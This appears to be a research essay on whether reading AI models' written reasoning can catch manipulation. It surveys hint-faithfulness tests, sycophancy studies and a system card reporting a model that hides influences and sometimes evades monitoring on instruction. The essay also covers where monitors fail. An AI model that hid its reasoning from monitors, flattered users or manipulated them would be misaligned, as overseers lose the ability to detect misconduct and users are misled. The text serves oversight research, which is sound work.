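Much of the doubt about written reasoning comes from tests of its faithfulness. Chen and colleagues slipped hints about the answer into questions, in work that Anthropic summarised in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). The models often switched to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

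However, these hints were very easy to use. One kind was a statement that a Stanford professor thought the answer was A. The evaluation organisation METR therefore tested harder hints in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It gave three models maths problems that they had failed in ten out of ten attempts, along with a hint to the answer. A model that then answered correctly had almost certainly used the hint. Some of the 131 hints took several steps to work out. In one, the model had to solve a brainteaser in an email and add four to the result.

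Among 21,272 responses in which the model couldn't have used the clue without written reasoning, METR found only three that might have left out both the steps and any mention of the clue. The models didn't always disclose that they had used a clue, even a complicated one. In an example METR made up, the model writes that the numbers came to it in a dream, then does the clue's arithmetic. The explanation is false, but a monitor could still follow the calculation.

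This is good evidence that a model's written reasoning reveals a lot when the model needs that reasoning to do the task. The main weakness is that the models usually ignored the clues, so METR had to write an unnatural prompt to make them use a clue reliably. METR acknowledges that this prompt may also have made the models mention the clues more often.

### How much accuracy survives without reasoning

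One way to measure how much a model depends on written reasoning is to calculate how much of its accuracy, beyond what guessing would give, remains when reasoning is off:

share kept = (accuracy with reasoning off − chance) / (accuracy with reasoning on − chance).

A share of 1 means the model does equally well without reasoning, and a share of 0 means it can only guess without it. The table shows this share for Qwen3-32B, calculated from Gong and colleagues' results on questions about conversations (ToMATO) and on the object-moving stories (HiToM). The shares are illustrative, and Gong and colleagues didn't report them.

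| Test | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Chance | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMATO, 4 options | 73.2% | 71.4% | 25% | 1.04 |
| HiToM, 15 options | 58.6% | 68.0% | 6.7% | 0.85 |
| HiToM, first-order questions only | 62.9% | 77.5% | 6.7% | 0.79 |
| HiToM, third-order questions only | 37.9% | 57.9% | 6.7% | 0.61 |
| HiToM, fourth-order questions only | 40.4% | 44.6% | 6.7% | 0.89 |

On ToMATO, the model lost no accuracy by answering directly. The models that Sprague and colleagues tested on mathematics kept only about 45% of their accuracy when they answered directly, assuming that guessing would score close to zero. So at least some social questions seem to depend much less on written reasoning than mathematics does.

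The HiToM figures are much less certain. If the 2,048-token limit cut off some of the reasoning before the model answered, the score with reasoning is too low and the share kept is too high. If the true score were 78%, for example, the share would be 0.73. In another of Gong and colleagues' experiments, the same model scored 52.5% with its built-in reasoning off, and using that score would lower the share to 0.75. The share would also fall to 0.73 if the chance level assumed guessing among three containers in the story instead of all 15 on the list.

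A high share doesn't show that the model reaches its answers the same way with reasoning on and off. It also doesn't show that the reasoning is useless to a monitor, since a model can write down the considerations behind an answer it would have given anyway.

### From a short quiz to a long scheme

Manipulating someone requires knowing something about what they believe, want or fear, so it draws on social inference. But it also takes other abilities. In Cosentino and colleagues' negotiations, the models' written reasoning often contained correct beliefs about the other side, but the models still used them poorly.

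Some kinds of deception require more reasoning than others. A chatbot that tells a user his business plan is brilliant only needs to detect that he hopes to hear it. A model that spent several weeks persuading an employee to hand over a password would have to choose a pretext, keep its story consistent, keep track of what it had told whom, and react when the employee became suspicious. Quizzes such as ToMATO are much more like the flattery than the password scheme.

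Reasoning sometimes hurts performance on the quizzes, but that is weak evidence that models can keep up a long deception without writing anything down. A direct answer may do well on a short story because a simple rule happens to work, as one might in the story about the pepper. No such rule would be enough for weeks of lying. To show that models can lie for that long without written reasoning, researchers would have to test them on long social tasks with reasoning off.

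A long scheme also gives a monitor more to read. Even if no single message takes written reasoning, the model has to keep track of the scheme in notes or in the conversation itself, and a monitor can read both. The danger that this kind of safety plan most clearly misses is therefore a large number of small manipulations, each too simple to require any reasoning.

### Telling people what they want to hear

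The best-studied small manipulation is sycophancy, in which a model gives up its own answer to agree with someone. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked six models questions with and without a suggested answer, which the prompt presented as either the user's or a Stanford professor's. On questions with a correct answer, the suggestion was always wrong. The table shows how often models gave up an initially correct answer.

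| Direct → step by step (%) | User's suggestion | Professor's suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 38.3 → 8.2 | 83.9 → 20.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.5 → 25.1 | 50.7 → 18.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 32.1 → 23.9 | 77.3 → 44.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 21.9 → 14.5 | 50.4 → 23.3 |
| o3-mini | 5.5 → 1.3 | 21.8 → 11.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.1 → 17.2 | 16.0 → 25.1 |

All six models were sometimes sycophantic when they answered directly, so sycophancy doesn't require written reasoning. Reasoning made five of them less sycophantic, often by a lot, which is a reason to keep it. It made Claude 3.5 Sonnet more sycophantic. The comparison for o3-mini is weaker because that model reasons privately even when the user asks for a direct answer.

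Reasoning also let the models justify accepting a suggested answer. Feng and colleagues examined the internal states of three open models to track which answer each favoured as it reasoned. The models already favoured the suggested answer before they wrote the first word, but this preference could change during the reasoning. When it grew stronger on factual questions, the text often contained calculation errors, contradictions or invented facts that supported the suggestion. On questions of opinion, the models tended to leave out opposing arguments.

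A monitor could catch a calculation error by redoing the sum. A one-sided argument is much harder to judge, because honest reasoning might also favor one side. The style of the reasoning doesn't help much either. Feng and colleagues found almost no change in its length, grammar or tone when the prompt contained a suggestion. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models that also accept images, likewise found that the length of the reasoning doesn't reliably predict whether the answer is sycophantic.

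### What innocent-looking reasoning is worth

Even so, models may write down their reasons when they don't have to. METR's study included the professor's opinion as a clue, and all three models could use it without any written reasoning. When METR used another model, o3, to judge from the text whether a model had used a clue, o3 detected 99% of cases even among the clues that never required reasoning. Reasoning models may also be easier to monitor than others. In *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*, the reasoning model QwQ 32B scored 81.7% for monitorability when the cue was a professor's opinion, compared with 43.9% for the non-reasoning model Qwen 2.5 72B.

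METR's result is the strongest objection to the argument, but it may not carry over to manipulation. The models couldn't solve the maths problems, so a model that relied on a clue had no real solution to show. A monitor could notice that the solution was missing even if the model never mentioned the clue. Persuading a user requires no such solution, and a model can write "the user seems worried, so I'll be reassuring" before either an honest answer or a manipulative one.

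*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) formalizes this point. Let *X* be the prompt, *Z* the reasoning and *O* the output. Monitoring depends on the conditional mutual information *I*(*Z*; *O* | *X*), which measures how much more a reader who has the prompt can learn about the output by also reading the reasoning. If a model writes the same kind of text whether it is about to be honest or manipulative, the text can't help the monitor predict which it will be.

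As a made-up example, suppose a model tries to manipulate the user in one conversation out of 100, and the monitor wrongly flags 4% of the innocent conversations.

| Manipulative conversations that the monitor catches | Chance that a conversation it passes is manipulative |
|---|---|
| 99% | 1 in 9,500 |
| 50% | 1 in 190 |
| None | 1 in 96 |

A monitor that catches half of the manipulation is useful because it finds many cases that would otherwise go unnoticed. But when it finds nothing, the risk of manipulation only falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 190. So the argument's conclusion holds if models are less open about manipulation than about using clues, and nobody has measured that well.

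METR's detector also raised false alarms, flagging 3.8% of the responses that hadn't used a clue. If only ten conversations in 10,000 were manipulative, a detector with the same error rates would catch all or nearly all of them but also flag about 380 that weren't. Korbak and colleagues point out that false alarms can be acceptable when they cause little trouble, for instance when the developer can have the model answer again.

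### What the GPT-6 Astra system card reports

Most of the studies so far used models from 2025 or earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a safety report on a much stronger model released that September. It says Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI measured this with tests from Guan and colleagues' *Monitoring Monitorability* (December 2025). In these tests, one model does a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first model did. In some tests, the monitor judges whether a change to the prompt, such as an added hint, influenced the answer. In others, it identifies which steps the model took to reach a solution, or whether the output has some property, such as cheating on a coding task. The score combines the share of real cases the monitor catches with the share of innocent cases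 it clears, so a monitor can't do well by flagging everything.

Guan and colleagues found that monitors do better when models reason for longer, and much better when they can read the reasoning than when they see only actions and answers. Both patterns still hold for Astra, but Astra writes less reasoning and more often writes little or none. When OpenAI compared reasoning of the same length, much of the gap with GPT-5.6 Sol closed. OpenAI concludes that Astra has less need and less tendency to write its reasoning down, which weakens both reasons Korbak and colleagues gave for expecting the plan to work.

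Astra needs to reason in writing less than earlier models did. When OpenAI prevents it from reasoning, it can still do far more than they could, including on questions that demand an immediate numerical answer. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can handle without reasoning may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI has no current plans to offer a version without reasoning. Even so, the result makes a calculation based on Qwen3-32B look out of date, and that calculation probably understates what current models can do without writing anything.

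In two of the tests, Astra remained harder to monitor even when it wrote as much as its predecessor. One of these tests apparently adds a patient's own opinion to a health question. The opinion changed Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning presented them as independent conclusions, which is very close to the sycophancy that Feng and colleagues describe. But Astra's final answers acknowledged the influence more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did, so a monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed an admission visible to the user.

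Astra can also control what it writes in its reasoning much better than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. OpenAI gave the models instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. Not long before, OpenAI had published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, which treated the lack of this ability as reassuring.

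When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. But OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text, and so suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that don't require written reasoning. The results OpenAI discusses in most detail concern coding, health questions and unauthorised actions, so they don't show how much manipulation of people can be done without written reasoning.

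OpenAI released Astra anyway, mainly because it judged the model to be better behaved. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. Astra could also have received fewer flags because it is harder to monitor, but the examples OpenAI gives are visible actions, such as using a password without permission, which a monitor can catch without reading the model's reasoning. A manipulative message may be harder to catch this way because its wording can look just like ordinary advice.

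### Would developers shorten the reasoning?

Developers already have a reason to shorten models' reasoning, since long text is slow and expensive to produce, and they would have another if it also lowered accuracy. Korbak and colleagues warn that penalising length during training could lead a model to leave important steps out of its text. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) says that technical and commercial pressures could take away this way of observing a model's reasoning.

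But the evidence on social inference gives developers only a weak motive to cut back on written reasoning. Reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's score on HiToM, made most of the models Feng and colleagues tested less sycophantic, and usually helped with indirect answers. A company is also unlikely to redesign a general-purpose model because of a two-point loss on conversation quizzes when reasoning helps so much with mathematics and programming. It would more plausibly let the model adjust how much it reasons about each question. The written reasoning would then get shorter mainly on easy questions, which may include many of the social ones.

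How developers shorten the reasoning also affects monitoring. Gong and colleagues' best cap for Qwen3-8B on HiToM still allowed 1,500 tokens, which is plenty for a monitor to read. Asking for the answer first and the reasons afterwards, as Sin and colleagues did, would be worse because the reasons could not have influenced the answer, even if the model wrote just as much.

Reasoning can also get shorter or less revealing without anyone intending it. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning during training, and it is still investigating why Astra became so much better at controlling what it writes. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) attributes some losses in monitorability to rewards that don't quite match what the developer wants. Other possible causes it lists include graders accidentally seeing the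 reasoning and the same model producing both the reasoning and the graded answer. The desire to make models better at understanding people is probably a minor threat to monitorability compared with these causes.

### Checks that don't depend on the reasoning

Developers can test which dangerous tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) says that a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) needs such tests if it relies on reading the model's reasoning. For manipulation, this would mean measuring how well a model persuades or deceives people with its reasoning off, in both short and long conversations. If it does much worse than with reasoning on, the written reasoning is a better safeguard than the quizzes suggest.

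Developers can also track monitorability as they train a model. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) uses another model to rate how legible the written reasoning is and how much of the necessary reasoning it includes. The paper advises against using these ratings as a training goal, since a model might learn to produce text that scores well without revealing more. Korbak and colleagues suggest that developers could go back to an earlier version of the model if monitorability falls during training.

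OpenAI's monitor for Astra reads the model's actions as well as its reasoning, and the company is looking into methods that read a model's internal activity or train it to confess to misbehaviour. Feng and colleagues' work on internal states suggests that reading internal activity could reveal sycophancy that the written reasoning hides, but they set out to explain the behaviour and didn't test a working monitor.

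For small manipulations, comparing a model's answers may work better than reading its reasoning. Feng and colleagues detected sycophancy by asking the same question with and without someone's opinion and checking whether the answer changed. A developer could do the same with other facts about the user. If a model says a savings product is low-risk when the customer sounds keen and high-risk when he sounds doubtful, at least one answer is wrong, regardless of the reasoning it wrote. Comparing answers wouldn't catch a model that tells everyone the same lie, so the developer would also have to check the answers against the product's terms.
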